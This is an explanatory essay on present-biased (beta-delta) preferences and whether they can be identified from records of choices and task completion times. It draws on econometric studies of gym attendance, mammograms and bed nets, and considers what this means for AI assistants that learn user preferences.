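# Can time-inconsistent preferences be identified from behavior well enough to guide AI assistants?

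## What present bias is and what an assistant would need to know

Present bias is the tendency to give the present moment extra weight over every later one. Economists use it to explain why people make a plan, go on believing in it, and drop it when the time comes. They call the preferences behind such behavior time-inconsistent, meaning that a person's ranking of the same dated options changes merely because time has passed. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), illustrate this with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suppose that on February 1 almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but that on April 1 most people would put the work off, even though they would then have to work an extra hour.

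A change of plan doesn't by itself prove time inconsistency. Someone who skips the gym after twisting an ankle may have wanted all along to skip it if that happened. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, therefore define consistency over contingent plans. Preferences are consistent if what a person wants when the day comes is what they wanted in advance for the circumstances of that day.

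An AI assistant that reorders groceries or manages a calendar gets much of its evidence about a user from their past choices. If present bias shaped those choices, the user wanted one thing in advance and another at the time, and the record may show only what they wanted at the time.

### The β-δ model

The standard economic model, exponential discounting, multiplies the utility of an event t periods away by δ^t, where δ is a number at or slightly below 1. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, concluded that people who discount in some other way would want to restrict their own later choices. For example, he had his own salary spread over twelve months rather than nine, and gave up the interest.

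The formula that most economists now use began as a model of something else. Phelps and Pollak wrote it down in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the generations after it. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied it to the successive moments of a single life, and O'Donoghue and Rabin supplied the term "present-biased preferences". In period t the person maximizes

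$$U_t = u_t + \beta \sum_{s=t+1}^{T} \delta^{\,s-t}\, u_s$$

Here u_s is the pleasures minus the pains the person feels in period s. The long-run discount factor δ captures ordinary impatience between any two adjacent future periods. The present-bias parameter β multiplies the terms for all future periods. The formula reduces to exponential discounting if β equals 1, and the person is present-biased if β is below 1. Ericson and Laibson report that typical estimates put β well below 1 and δ close to 1.

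The inconsistency comes from the sequence of weights, which runs 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. From today's standpoint, moving a pleasure from day 10 to day 11 multiplies its value by δ. Once day 10 arrives, the same delay multiplies its value by βδ, only because day 10 is now the present.

A lower δ cannot replace β, because exponential discounting cannot explain any noticeable impatience over a single day. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) show this in *Present Bias* with a simple calculation. If a person discounts exponentially and cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow, a day one year from now gets a weight of 0.99^365, or about 0.026. That person would have to care roughly 40 times more about today than about the same date next year, which nobody does.

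Psychologists had already proposed a hyperbolic discount curve, which weights an event t periods away by 1/(1+kt), with k setting the steepness. The hyperbola and the β-δ curve produce similar reversals but differ in when the reversals happen. Suppose a person can have a reward worth 100 units of utility on some date, or one worth 110 a day later. Let k = 1 for the hyperbola, and β = 0.7 and δ = 1 for the β-δ model. If the smaller reward is available now, both models predict that the person takes it (100 against 55 with the hyperbola, 100 against 77 with β-δ). If it is 30 days away, both predict that the person prefers to wait for the larger one. If it is one day away, the hyperbola predicts that the person still prefers the smaller reward (50 against about 37), while β-δ predicts that the person prefers to wait (70 against 77). With these values, the person prefers to wait under the hyperbola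 only when the smaller reward is more than nine days away, but under β-δ whenever neither reward is immediate.

O'Donoghue and Rabin concede in their 2015 article that economists adopted β-δ largely because it is easier to work with. They also think it fits the psychology better, and cite experiments that delayed every payoff slightly and found almost no departure from exponential discounting. But they acknowledge that few studies compare the two forms directly. Ericson and Laibson list how long "now" lasts among the open questions, and an assistant that must decide whether to ask about lunch at nine or at noon would need some answer.

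Both curves apply to utility, and a payment is not the same as a loss of utility. Someone with money in the bank who pays for a gym membership today gives up other consumption later, mostly without noticing. A log of payments is therefore a poor guide to present bias unless the person is short of cash. The effort of exercising, by contrast, is an immediate loss of utility for most people. Ericson and Laibson point out that the model predicts that the rare person who greatly enjoys the physical sensation will exercise too much. Anyone who applies the model has to know beforehand which part of an activity a particular person feels immediately.

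### A worked example: one visit to the gym

Suppose a gym visit takes effort that lowers a person's utility by 6 units on the day and brings 8 units of benefit the day after. Let δ = 1 and β = 0.7. On the evening before, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so β multiplies both. Going is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4, and the person plans to go. On the day, the effort is immediate, so β multiplies only the benefit. Going is now worth −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4, so the person skips the visit.

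Ericson and Laibson give the general condition for a conflict between plan and choice, which is b > c > βb for a cost c, a benefit b and δ = 1. Here that means any cost between 5.6 and 8. At a cost of 5 the person plans to go and goes, and at a cost of 9 they never plan to go. Present bias changes what this person does only when the cost is within that range, so a user whose costs nearly always fall outside it will show little sign of present bias.

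In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) introduced a separate parameter, β̂ (read "beta-hat"), for what the person expects on the evening before. It is the value of β that they believe they will have in the future. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β and predicts their own behavior correctly. A naive person has β̂ = 1 and expects to carry out every plan. A partially naive person has a β̂ between β and 1, so they know they will be tempted but underestimate how much.

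In the gym example, a sophisticated person foresees that the visit will be worth −0.4 to them when the time comes. They would agree in advance to a penalty for skipping, provided that it exceeds 0.4 and that they would feel it at once. (If the charge arrived a day later, β would shrink it too, and it would have to exceed about 0.57.) They expect never to pay the penalty, and they value the visit it secures at 1.4 the evening before, so they would give up as much as 1.4 that evening to have it in place. Restrictions or penalties that people place on their own later choices are called commitment devices, and a naive person sees no need for them.

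A partially naive person expects to go if 8β̂ is more than 6, or β̂ is above 0.75. Someone with β̂ = 0.8 therefore turns down the penalty, just as a fully naive person would, despite knowing that they are present-biased. Someone with β̂ = 0.72 expects to fall short by only 0.24, and would think a penalty of 0.3 is enough. On the day, they fall short by 0.4, so they skip the gym, pay the 0.3, and end up worse off than if nobody had offered them the penalty.

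### What identification means

So far the example has started from known values of β, b and c, but an assistant has to infer those values from choices. The question of identification is whether it could do so even with unlimited data. Under the usual definition for statistical models, given in *A general theory of identification* (Bojinov, 2020), a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always imply different distributions of the data. If two values imply the same distribution, no amount of data can tell them apart. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts more than two dozen terms for refinements of this idea in econometrics alone. The most important distinction here is between point identification, where unlimited data would determine a parameter's exact value, and set identification, where they would only narrow it to a range.

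Suppose the effort of a gym visit varies from day to day with the weather and the traffic. An analyst can measure this effort but sees only what the person does on the day. After enough days, the analyst can tell that the person goes when the effort is below 5.6 and stays at home when it is above. In the model this cut-off equals βb, so it fits a person with β = 0.7 and a benefit of 8 as well as it fits a person with no present bias (β = 1) and a benefit of 5.6. Observing a thousand more days would make the estimate of the cut-off more precise but would not help distinguish the two explanations. An analyst willing to assume that β lies between 0.5 and 1 could achieve set identification of the benefit, but the set would be wide, from 5.6 to 11.2.

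If the person also makes some binding choices the evening before, β multiplies both the cost and the benefit and drops out of the comparison, so the person signs up whenever the effort will be below 8. The evening cut-off equals b and the cut-off on the day equals βb, so dividing the second by the first gives β = 0.7.

This solution makes the strong assumption that nothing happened overnight that the person noticed and the analyst did not. A bad night's sleep, like present bias, can lead someone who planned to go to stay in bed instead. Economists call such surprises taste shocks. Real data also seldom include measured effort and binding sign-ups, and Heidhues and Strack (2021) prove in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* that even complete data on when people finish a task can leave β undetermined.

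Present bias is one of several theories that can explain such reversals. Ericson and Laibson group these theories under the term "present-focused" preferences. In one alternative, people have stable preferences but find it unpleasant to resist temptation, so they would pay to keep doughnuts out of the house even if they would never eat them. A present-biased person would pay for a commitment only if it changed what they did. In another alternative, people take immediate rewards because a promised reward may never arrive. They have no self-control problem and no use for a penalty, so an assistant that offered them one would be mistaking a sensible precaution for present bias.

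### Why good predictions can go with wrong values

The two explanations of the 5.6 cut-off predict the same behavior every day, but they value the visits differently. On a day when the effort is 6, the visit is worth −0.4 under the explanation without present bias, but +2 by the person's own plan, which weights cost and benefit equally. An assistant that had settled on the explanation without present bias would cancel the class the person had booked, and its developers could not detect the mistake from its attendance forecasts.

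*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) gives a similar example, an imaginary "smart pantry" that learns from what its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos and copes by buying only a few small bags. The pantry detects how fast the bags disappear and orders larger ones, then more of them. It predicts what the owner will eat very well, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to and is ambivalent about having the pantry at all. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an inversion problem because the goal is to infer a mental state from behavior. They compare it to sonar, where the time an echo takes to return reveals a distance only to someone who knows how sound travels through water, and collecting more echoes cannot replace that knowledge.

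The pantry example is hypothetical, but they also describe an audit of Facebook. In the United States, its news feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the auditors controlled for the user's interest in what those friends posted. When asked directly, users valued posts by friends of their own race and of other races about equally. The likely cause is quick, automatic scrolling, since the pattern did not appear in a Facebook feature where people choose more deliberately. The audit is therefore evidence that deployed systems can learn the wrong preferences from accurate records of behavior, but not evidence about present bias.

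Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, describe a person's actual choice as the choice they would make on careful reflection plus an error. They point out that recommender systems that suggest what similar people chose implicitly assume this error is zero on average. If people would stick to their plan on careful reflection, present bias violates that assumption, because it predictably leads them to choose too little of whatever takes effort now and too much of whatever is pleasant now. Averaging over more choices, or over more people with the same bias, does not remove this error.

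The same difficulty affects the two main ways AI developers turn human choices into goals for a machine. One of them uses a reward model, which learns from people's choices or ratings to score possible outputs. Developers then use the scores to train an AI system, so any errors in how the reward model represents people's preferences become part of the system's goals.

Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, infers a reward function (a rule that assigns a value to each situation or action) from observed behavior, given a model of how reward produces behavior. As Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note, many reward functions can explain the same behavior equally well. (The "hyperbolic" in their title refers to a kind of geometry and has nothing to do with discounting.)

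Inferences about preferences therefore depend heavily on the model of behavior used. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, observe that the usual model assumes people act optimally apart from random noise. Their example is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A system using the usual model can predict this person's smoking very well and conclude that the person values smoking.

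Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that this kind of confusion can be complete for a different bias. Their user learns by trial and error which of several options pays off, but misperceives successes and failures at fixed rates. For every such user there is an unbiased user, in a world with different success rates, whose actions follow exactly the same distribution, so an observer who sees only the actions can only guess which of the two it is watching. If the user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, the misperception multiplies each success rate by a constant, much as β multiplies the benefit of exercise.

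### Three things an assistant might need

Depending on its job, an assistant might need a forecast of what the user will do, the utilities behind the user's choices, or a measure of how well the user foresees their own bias. Each requires different data.

Forecasting what the user will do requires the least information. A calendar agent that decides whether to keep Tuesday evening free for the gym only needs to know how likely the user is to go, which it can estimate from past Tuesdays. It can use the cut-off of 5.6 without knowing which combination of β and b produces it. But the forecast stays accurate only while conditions stay the same. If the gym starts to require binding reservations a day ahead, the relevant cut-off rises to 8, and an agent that has seen only same-day decisions will underestimate how often the user signs up.

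An assistant that recommends things or acts on the user's behalf needs to know the utilities themselves, so it has to separate β from b. According to O'Donoghue and Rabin's 2015 article, this requires combining choices between now and later with choices between two later dates. They mention studies that paired households' credit-card borrowing, which present bias strongly affects, with their retirement saving, which depends mainly on δ. Other studies paired how hard unemployed people looked for work with the lowest wage they would accept. An assistant that sees only its own app will often observe only one behavior in such a pair. Even if it observed both, it would still have to decide whether to follow the user's plan or the user's impulse. O'Donoghue and Rabin favor the plan but admit that economists have no agreed criterion.

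The user's awareness, β̂, determines what kind of help will work. The penalty of 0.3 would not have harmed a person who saw no need for it, but it left the partially naive person who accepted it worse off. Estimating β̂ requires choices that depend on people's predictions about themselves, such as purchases now for use later, and O'Donoghue and Rabin report that clean data of this sort have been hard to find. A commitment suggests at least some sophistication, and one that fails suggests some naivete, but neither is enough to calculate β̂. Buying small bags of snacks is also ambiguous evidence. In the pantry story it is a deliberate compromise with temptation, but O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that people would buy the same bags if they wrongly predicted, on every trip to the shop, that they would not want much.

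An assistant that gets β̂ wrong can do harm even when it imposes nothing. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin show that an attractive new option can lead a partly naive person to do nothing. Their example is an employee who would sign up at once for a retirement plan with a single fund. Given a menu of funds, the same employee keeps intending to work out soon which is best, and never signs up. An assistant that found this employee a better fund could have the same effect.

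## Estimating present bias from records of everyday choices

The gym example was simple to solve because the analyst could measure the effort of each visit and also saw binding sign-ups from the evening before. A shopping history or a calendar usually contains neither, only what a person chose and some of the circumstances. Economists who try to recover β and δ from such records use dynamic discrete choice models, which treat each entry as a choice made by someone who is also thinking about future choices.

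### How the models work

The model divides time into periods, such as days. In each period the person is in some state x, a set of circumstances that the analyst can also see, such as how fit they are and whether it is raining. They choose one of a few options. Option k gives them an immediate utility of u_k(x) plus a random shock, and it affects the probability of each state in the next period. The person knows the shock before choosing, but the analyst never sees it.

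These are the taste shocks described earlier, but here they are assumed to follow a known distribution and to be independent from one period to the next. A back injury that lasts a month violates independence unless the model includes it in the state. Most versions of the model also assume rational expectations, meaning that people know the true odds of moving from state to state.

From a long enough record, the analyst can work out how often people choose each option in each state, and how often each option leads to each later state. The choice frequencies reveal how people value the options. With the standard distribution for the shocks (type 1 extreme value), the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another equals the difference in their value to the person at that moment. In notation simplified from Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount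 Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, the log-odds of option k against a reference option 0 are

$$\ln\frac{P_k(x)}{P_0(x)} = u_k(x) - u_0(x) + \beta\delta\,\bigl[V_k(x) - V_0(x)\bigr]$$

Here V_k(x) is the utility the person expects from the next period onward after choosing k, with those later periods discounted relative to one another by δ but not β. If someone goes to the gym on 40 percent of the days in a given state, the log-odds are ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4. On average, going is worth 0.4 less to them than staying at home, in units set by the spread of the shocks.

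Choices reveal only differences in utility, so the analyst fixes the utility of the reference option, u_0(x), at zero. This would be harmless in a single state, but analysts usually do it in every state. For the gym-goer, this assumes that an evening at home is equally pleasant whether or not they are fit. If fitness makes those evenings more pleasant, the model leaves out that benefit of exercise. Abbring and colleagues point out that records of this kind cannot show that the assumption is wrong, though it affects many of the model's predictions about what people would do if conditions changed.

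### Any β and δ can fit the same record

The equation has too many unknowns. Rust showed in 1994 that records of this kind cannot determine δ even for people without present bias, and Magnac and Thesmar worked out the extent of the problem in 2002. Abbring and colleagues prove a version for people with present bias, showing that for any β and δ, exactly one utility function, given the normalization, reproduces every choice probability.

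The proof works backward from the last period. There is no future after it, so the log-odds equal the utilities, and the analyst can calculate the value of arriving in each state. One period earlier, the log-odds equal the utility plus βδ times a difference in future value, which the analyst now knows. For any β and δ the analyst chooses, subtracting the second term from the log-odds gives a utility that satisfies the equation. The analyst can repeat this step back to the first period without reaching a contradiction.

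Suppose the gym-goer is in the next-to-last period and a visit raises their expected future utility by 2. If βδ is 0.7, the immediate utility of going must be −0.4 − 1.4 = −1.8. If βδ is 1, it must be −2.4. Someone who mildly dislikes exercise and gives the future less weight therefore goes on 40 percent of days, as does someone who dislikes exercise more and gives the future full weight. Heidhues and Strack prove a similar theorem about when people finish tasks, and there is another for inverse reinforcement learning.

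### Using changes that affect only the future

The standard remedy is to find two states in which an option has the same immediate utility but different later consequences. The assumption that such a pair exists is an exclusion restriction. Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, suggest loyalty schemes, such as a free coffee after ten purchases, as a possible source of such pairs. If a gym ran a similar scheme, a visit would take the same effort whether the card was nearly empty or nearly full, but the reward would be closer when the card was nearly full.

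Suppose that a visit raises future utility by 2 when the card is nearly empty and by 3 when it is nearly full, and that the person goes on 40 percent of days in the first case and 57 percent in the second. The log-odds of going rise by about 0.7. Since the effort has not changed, this rise must equal βδ times the extra unit of future utility, so βδ is about 0.7. The immediate utility of going is then −1.8, which rules out the alternative of −2.4.

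The analyst can calculate the 2 and the 3 from the data. In the last period, the value of arriving in state x equals −ln P_0(x) plus a constant that is the same in every state. Ignoring the constant, this value is about 2.3 where people choose the reference option 10 percent of the time and 0.7 where they choose it half the time. The analyst combines these values with the odds of reaching each state to get the future gain from a visit.

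Two periods can reveal only the product βδ, because a person looking one period ahead always applies both factors. Separating them takes at least three periods. On day 1, the person weighs day 3 against day 2 using δ alone, but they know that on day 2 they will use βδ. A sophisticated person takes this coming disagreement into account, and it leaves a trace in what they do on day 1. Let γ stand for βδ, and let L be the difference in day-1 log-odds between two states that satisfy an exclusion restriction. Then

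$$L = A\gamma + B\gamma\delta + C\gamma^2$$

The analyst can calculate A, B and C from the observed choices and transitions, and already knows γ from a similar comparison on day 2. If B and γ are not zero, the analyst can solve the equation for δ, then divide γ by δ to get β.

With more periods the equations get longer, but each exclusion restriction still yields one polynomial equation in β and δ with known coefficients. Two such equations describe two curves, which cross at a finite number of points unless they share a segment. Abbring and colleagues use this to bound the number of solutions. If there are T periods and the two restrictions apply in periods t_a and t_b, at most (T − t_a)(T − t_b) pairs of β and δ fit. With an infinite horizon and J states, at most J² pairs fit. Additional restrictions can rule out some of these pairs, and if no pair fits, the model is wrong.

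Under stronger assumptions, only one set of discounting parameters fits the observed choices. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proves this for sophisticated people who face a known final period and whose utility function stays the same throughout. As the end approaches, the future changes but immediate utilities don't, so changes in people's choices over time can be used to identify how they discount. An assistant that relied on this would misread a user whose tastes were gradually changing, because it would attribute the change in behavior to discounting.

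All of these results are about sophisticated people, who correctly predict their own later choices, so the analyst can infer their forecasts from those choices. A naive person acts on a mistaken forecast, which the record of choices does not show. Tsubota assumes full sophistication for this reason, and the method of Abbring and colleagues does not readily extend to naive people either.

### Why the product is easier to estimate than its parts

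With limited data, only the term Bγδ in the three-period equation distinguishes β from δ, because the other two terms contain them only as a product. A small error in the measured log-odds has little effect on the estimate of γ but can greatly change the estimate of δ. The estimate of β then changes in the opposite direction, which leaves the product the same.

Abbring and colleagues demonstrate the problem with simulated samples of a million people who choose over three periods, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. Their estimator recovers both numbers from the exact choice probabilities. Across 100 samples with ordinary sampling error, the estimates stay close to the curve β = 0.4/δ but spread widely along it, so the estimates of the product βδ are fairly precise, but those of β and δ are not. The curve includes the point β = 1 and δ = 0.4, where there is no present bias. A model that leaves out present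 bias, fitted to choices from the same population, gives an estimate of 0.40 for δ.

They attribute the imprecision to how indirectly exclusion restrictions detect preference reversals. An experimenter can observe a reversal directly by offering the same two rewards at different distances in time. An analyst with only a record of everyday choices has to assume β = 1, work out δ from one exclusion restriction, and check whether that δ also satisfies the other. A mismatch is evidence of a reversal, but the evidence is weak because each restriction involves a whole sequence of expected later choices. They suggest looking instead at whether people willingly restrict their own future options, which they had not seen anyone use formally to identify a model of this kind.

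For daily records, δ must be extremely close to 1 from one day to the next, so βδ is practically equal to β. An assistant with a valid exclusion restriction could therefore use the well-estimated product as its measure of present bias, without separating β from δ. This doesn't work for longer periods, over which ordinary impatience adds up. The measure also includes anything else that makes people respond weakly to the future, such as not having thought about it.

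A study of margarine purchases illustrates the second difficulty. Shoppers become attached to the brand they last bought, so someone who plans ahead should avoid getting attached to a brand that is usually expensive. The exclusion restriction is that one brand's price does not affect the pleasure of eating another. Using a model without present bias, Daljord, Dubé and Kong estimated a weekly δ of 0.41, which would give utility four weeks away a weight of less than 3 percent. Strong present bias might explain such a low estimate, but shoppers may also never have considered that buying a brand makes them more attached to it. Abbring and colleagues added β to the model and report that it was again hard to separate from δ, but they have withheld the estimates because the proprietary data have not been cleared for release.

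### Mammograms and a proof that failed

*Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2010) is the best-known attempt to estimate β, δ and β̂ together from ordinary survey records. It studies breast cancer screening using the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews older Americans every two years. The sample has 12,307 observations of 7,021 women aged 51 to 64 with no cancer diagnosis. About 76 percent had a mammogram in a given survey period. In the model, a mammogram has immediate downsides, mostly discomfort and anxiety, and lowers the risk of death or poor health two years later.

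One of their exclusion restrictions concerns the woman's mother. Women whose mothers were still alive or had lived past 70 were less likely to die within two years, but a mother's longevity should not affect how unpleasant the examination is. If two women differ only in this respect, a difference in how often they get screened should reflect how much they care about the future.

In the 2010 working paper, Fang and Wang estimate β and δ at about 0.72 each over a two-year period, and β̂ at more than 0.99. If these estimates are right, the women are present-biased and almost completely unaware of it. When Fang and Wang used information about fathers instead of mothers, the estimates of β and δ rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, and β̂ hardly changed.

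Some of the other restrictions are harder to accept. Health insurance is on the list of variables assumed to affect only the future, but it can also make a mammogram cheaper on the day. Insured women were more likely to be screened, and the model attributes this entirely to the effect of insurance on their future health or income. Fang and Wang would defend this by saying that they regard the burden of a mammogram as mostly psychological and physical. But even a modest effect of insurance on the price would distort the estimates of all three parameters.

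The sample is also small for the task. In Fang and Wang's simulations with 12,500 observations, the estimates of β had a standard deviation of about 0.16 around a true value of 0.6. That is roughly twice the standard error they report for the real data, and the simulations assume every exclusion restriction is correct.

A more basic objection is to the proof that the three parameters can be identified at all. Fang and Wang argued that enough exclusion restrictions produce more equations than unknowns. The transversality theorem then implies that, for almost all possible data sets, no parameter values satisfy all the equations. The true values must satisfy them because the model generated the data, and Fang and Wang concluded that no other values do.

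Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, show that the conclusion does not follow. "Almost all" allows for exceptions that take up no volume in the space of possible data sets, as a line takes up no volume in a room. The data sets that the model can generate together make up such an exception, so we can't conclude anything about them from the theorem.

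They give an example in which a model predicts three measurements, each equal to a₁ + a₂. Almost any three numbers will contradict this model, because they will not be equal. If the three numbers are equal, we can learn the sum a₁ + a₂ from them, but not a₁ or a₂ separately. The example has more equations than unknowns, as the mammography model does, so Fang and Wang's argument would wrongly imply that both parameters are identified.

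The proof failed, but its claim could still be true. Abbring and Daljord leave open whether partially naive preferences can be identified in this model, and Abbring and colleagues think the mammography model may turn out to be formally identified. Until someone settles the question, the estimate of β̂ could be one of several that fit the data equally well, so an assistant should not conclude from it that people are unaware of their present bias.

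### Bed nets in Odisha

Mahajan and colleagues collected extra data to help identify time-inconsistent preferences. In 2007 a micro-lender in rural Odisha, a state in eastern India with a high rate of malaria, offered its clients insecticide-treated bed nets on credit. A single net cost 173 rupees and a double 223, when a day of farm work paid about 50. The nets needed new insecticide after six months and again after twelve. Households could pay 15 to 18 rupees for each treatment or buy a more expensive contract that included both. Of the 566 households in the final sample, 287 bought at least one net, and about half of these chose the contract that included the treatments.

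Before the sale, interviewers asked people to hold up zero to ten fingers to show how likely they thought an adult was to catch malaria within a year when sleeping without a net, under an untreated net or under a treated one. The exclusion restriction is that expecting more protection from a net gives someone more reason to buy it but does not change what it costs them today. The survey also means researchers don't have to assume that people know the true risk. Without these answers, an assistant could mistake pessimism about a product for present bias. The restriction fails if worrying about malaria is itself unpleasant, because a net would then bring immediate relief.

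Households probably differed in their preferences, so Mahajan and colleagues allowed for three types: time-consistent, naive and sophisticated. They did not observe anyone's type, so they looked for evidence of it by asking people to choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, and then repeating the choices with both dates three months later. About a quarter of respondents reversed their choice at least once in the way that present bias predicts. The method requires these reversals to be related to a person's type but otherwise unrelated to whether they buy a net.

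With three periods of choices, these ingredients determine the following:

| Type | Exactly determined | Only narrowed to a set |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | Utilities and δ | Nothing |
| Sophisticated | Utilities, β and δ | Nothing |
| Naive | The product βδ and utilities in later periods | β and δ separately |
| Partially naive | The product βδ and utilities in later periods | β, δ and β̂ |

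The difference comes from how people forecast their own behavior. The analyst can infer βδ for everyone from choices in the second period. A sophisticated person uses βδ to predict what they will do later, so the analyst can reconstruct the prediction. A naive person predicts using δ alone, which the analyst does not know. If the analyst can learn δ from another source, they can determine both β and β̂ exactly, even for partially naive people. In their main estimates, Mahajan and colleagues therefore assume that all households share one δ and that nobody is partially naive.

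They estimate that 36 percent of households are time-consistent, 48 percent naive and 16 percent sophisticated, so about two thirds have time-inconsistent preferences. The shared δ is almost exactly 1 over six months. The estimates of β are extreme, at 0.06 for naive households (standard error 0.06) and 0.16 for sophisticated ones (standard error 0.07). The median respondent expected a malaria episode to cost 2,330 rupees if it struck a working man. With a β of 0.06, a naive household would treat that future loss as equivalent to losing about 140 rupees today, which is less than the price of the cheapest net.

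Other studies have found much weaker present bias. Mahajan and colleagues cite average values of β between 0.83 and 0.90 from laboratory experiments on effort, 0.55 from a study of gym attendance, and about 0.37 from a study of hypertension care in rural Punjab. Their own model fits the data only with a very low β, because nearly half the households turned down a net that they believed to be highly effective. Any obstacle that the model omits, such as distrust of the lender, could also lower the estimate.

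The division between naive and sophisticated households is less informative than it looks. To reduce the number of parameters, the model uses a formula from genetics that sets the shares of the three types at p², 2p(1 − p) and (1 − p)². With p = 0.6, these are 36, 48 and 16 percent. The estimated share of time-consistent households therefore determines the other two shares. The payment choices add little information, since the estimated share of time-consistent households is 36 percent among people who never reversed a choice and 35 percent among those who did.

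The estimates of β also depend on other assumptions. When Mahajan and colleagues allow time-consistent households to have a different δ from the rest, β becomes 0.10 for naive households and 0.05 for sophisticated ones, which reverses the order of the two types. When they require both types to have the same β, it is 0.08, with δ still close to 1. When they assign each household a type from its payment choices and contract, β is close to 1 and δ is 0.08. The last two versions give about the same product βδ for present-biased households, but one attributes nearly all the discounting to β and the other to δ, much like the simulated estimates that lay along a curve.

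Mahajan and colleagues argue for the version with low β. When types are assigned directly, about three quarters of households are labeled time-consistent from the outset, so only a low δ can explain why so few bought nets. They also simulated a population with all three types and fitted a model that allowed only one. This produced a misleadingly low δ, as the same restriction does with the real data. These results are reasonable evidence that a mixture of types fits better than a single impatient type, but weaker evidence for the particular values of β.

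What an adviser should do depends heavily on which version is right. Using their main estimates, Mahajan and colleagues calculate that present bias costs the median household between 488 and 812 rupees in additional malaria expenses over the study period. The higher figure is about four times the price of a net, but a naive household deciding whether to buy one would weigh the 812 rupees as if they were 47. If β were close to 1 and δ were 0.08, the same refusals would reflect what the households had wanted all along, and an assistant that urged them to buy would be overriding their preferences.

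Choosing the contract that included the treatments was not a reliable sign that a household was aware of its present bias. After six months, owners re-treated 92 percent of the nets they had bought under this contract, compared with 36 percent of nets whose owners had to pay for re-treatment at the time. But according to the model, sophisticated households were slightly less likely than naive ones to choose the contract. Mahajan and colleagues think the sophisticated households' present bias was too strong for the contract to appeal to them. A user's purchase of a commitment device is therefore poor evidence of sophistication, at least when the device also has other attractions.

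### Life-cycle saving and the parametric alternative

Researchers who have no exclusion restriction can instead assume a specific form for the utility function and the rest of the model. Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman did this in 2007 with a model of lifetime saving and borrowing that includes uncertain wages, borrowing limits, dependents, credit cards, retirement, and both liquid and illiquid assets. They chose the discount factors that brought the model closest to real households' retirement wealth, credit-card debt and tendency for spending to follow income. According to Fang and Wang's summary, the main estimates imply annual discount rates of 48.5 percent in the short term and 4.3 percent in the long term, which correspond to a β of about 0.70 and a δ of about 0.96. β and δ can be estimated separately because households hold costly debt alongside substantial retirement savings, but only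 if the model correctly describes their income risk, borrowing limits and reasons for holding illiquid assets. Abbring and colleagues note that even with those assumptions, a range of combinations of β and δ fit almost equally well, as in their own simulations. Paserman used the same general approach to estimate present bias among unemployed workers from how long they searched and what wages they accepted, and found that the results changed with the assumed distribution of wage offers.

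## Estimating present bias from when people finish tasks

Assumptions about distributions matter even more when the only data are the dates on which people finish tasks. An assistant sees many such dates, such as when a user submits a report, pays a bill or files a tax return. A user who always finishes at the last minute may be procrastinating, but a person with no present bias may also finish late after waiting for a convenient day. Wasserman and Frakes (2020), in *Procrastination in the Workplace*, found that US patent examiners completed nearly half of their first substantive reports immediately before the deadline. They attribute this to procrastination, and rightly rely on several other signs as well.

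### Waiting for a better day

Heidhues and Strack model a person who has one task and a deadline. Each day the person learns the payoff from doing the task that day, which can be positive or negative, and then does it or waits. The payoffs are drawn independently from the same distribution, which the person knows, and there is a penalty for missing the deadline. The analyst does not see the payoffs but knows the exact completion rate for each day, which is the probability that someone who has not yet finished does so that day.

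The chance that a later day will be better makes waiting valuable, and economists call this the option value of waiting. The person does the task if today's payoff y is higher than the value of waiting, v_t. On the last day, v_t is the penalty multiplied by βδ. For a sophisticated person, the earlier values follow by working backward:

$$v_t = \beta\delta\,\Pr(y > v_{t+1})\,E[y \mid y > v_{t+1}] + \delta\,\Pr(y \le v_{t+1})\,v_{t+1}$$

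The first term covers the case where they do the task tomorrow, and the second covers the case where they wait again. The second term has no β because v_{t+1} already includes it. A naive person makes the same kind of calculation but expects to use a cut-off of v_{t+1}/β tomorrow, as someone without present bias would.

Heidhues and Strack prove that the value of waiting never rises as the deadline approaches, because fewer chances of a good day remain. Completion rates therefore rise or stay level toward the deadline, whatever the person's β, δ and β̂. In this model, a rush at the end isn't evidence of present bias, because time-consistent people rush too.

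Refusing an earlier deadline is equally uninformative. An earlier deadline leaves fewer chances of a good day, so nobody in the model wants one, not even a sophisticated person with strong present bias. However, Bisin and Hyndman (2018), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, report strong demand among students for self-imposed deadlines, which suggests that the students' work did not fit the model's assumption of an independent draw from the same distribution each day.

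### Why any rising pattern fits any β and δ

Heidhues and Strack's main result is the converse. If completion rates never fall toward the deadline and stay strictly between 0 and 1, then for any β, δ and penalty, some distribution of payoffs makes a sophisticated person with those parameters finish at exactly those rates. The same is true of a fully naive person if δ is below 1. Partially naive people also have rising completion rates, but the proof does not show that they can produce every rising pattern.

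In the general theorem about everyday choices, the analyst could choose a different utility for each state. Heidhues and Strack instead require payoffs to come from the same distribution every day, though it can have any shape. For a sophisticated person, they place one possible payoff at each day's cut-off and set the probabilities to match the increases in the completion rate. They then find the cut-offs by solving a set of linear equations.

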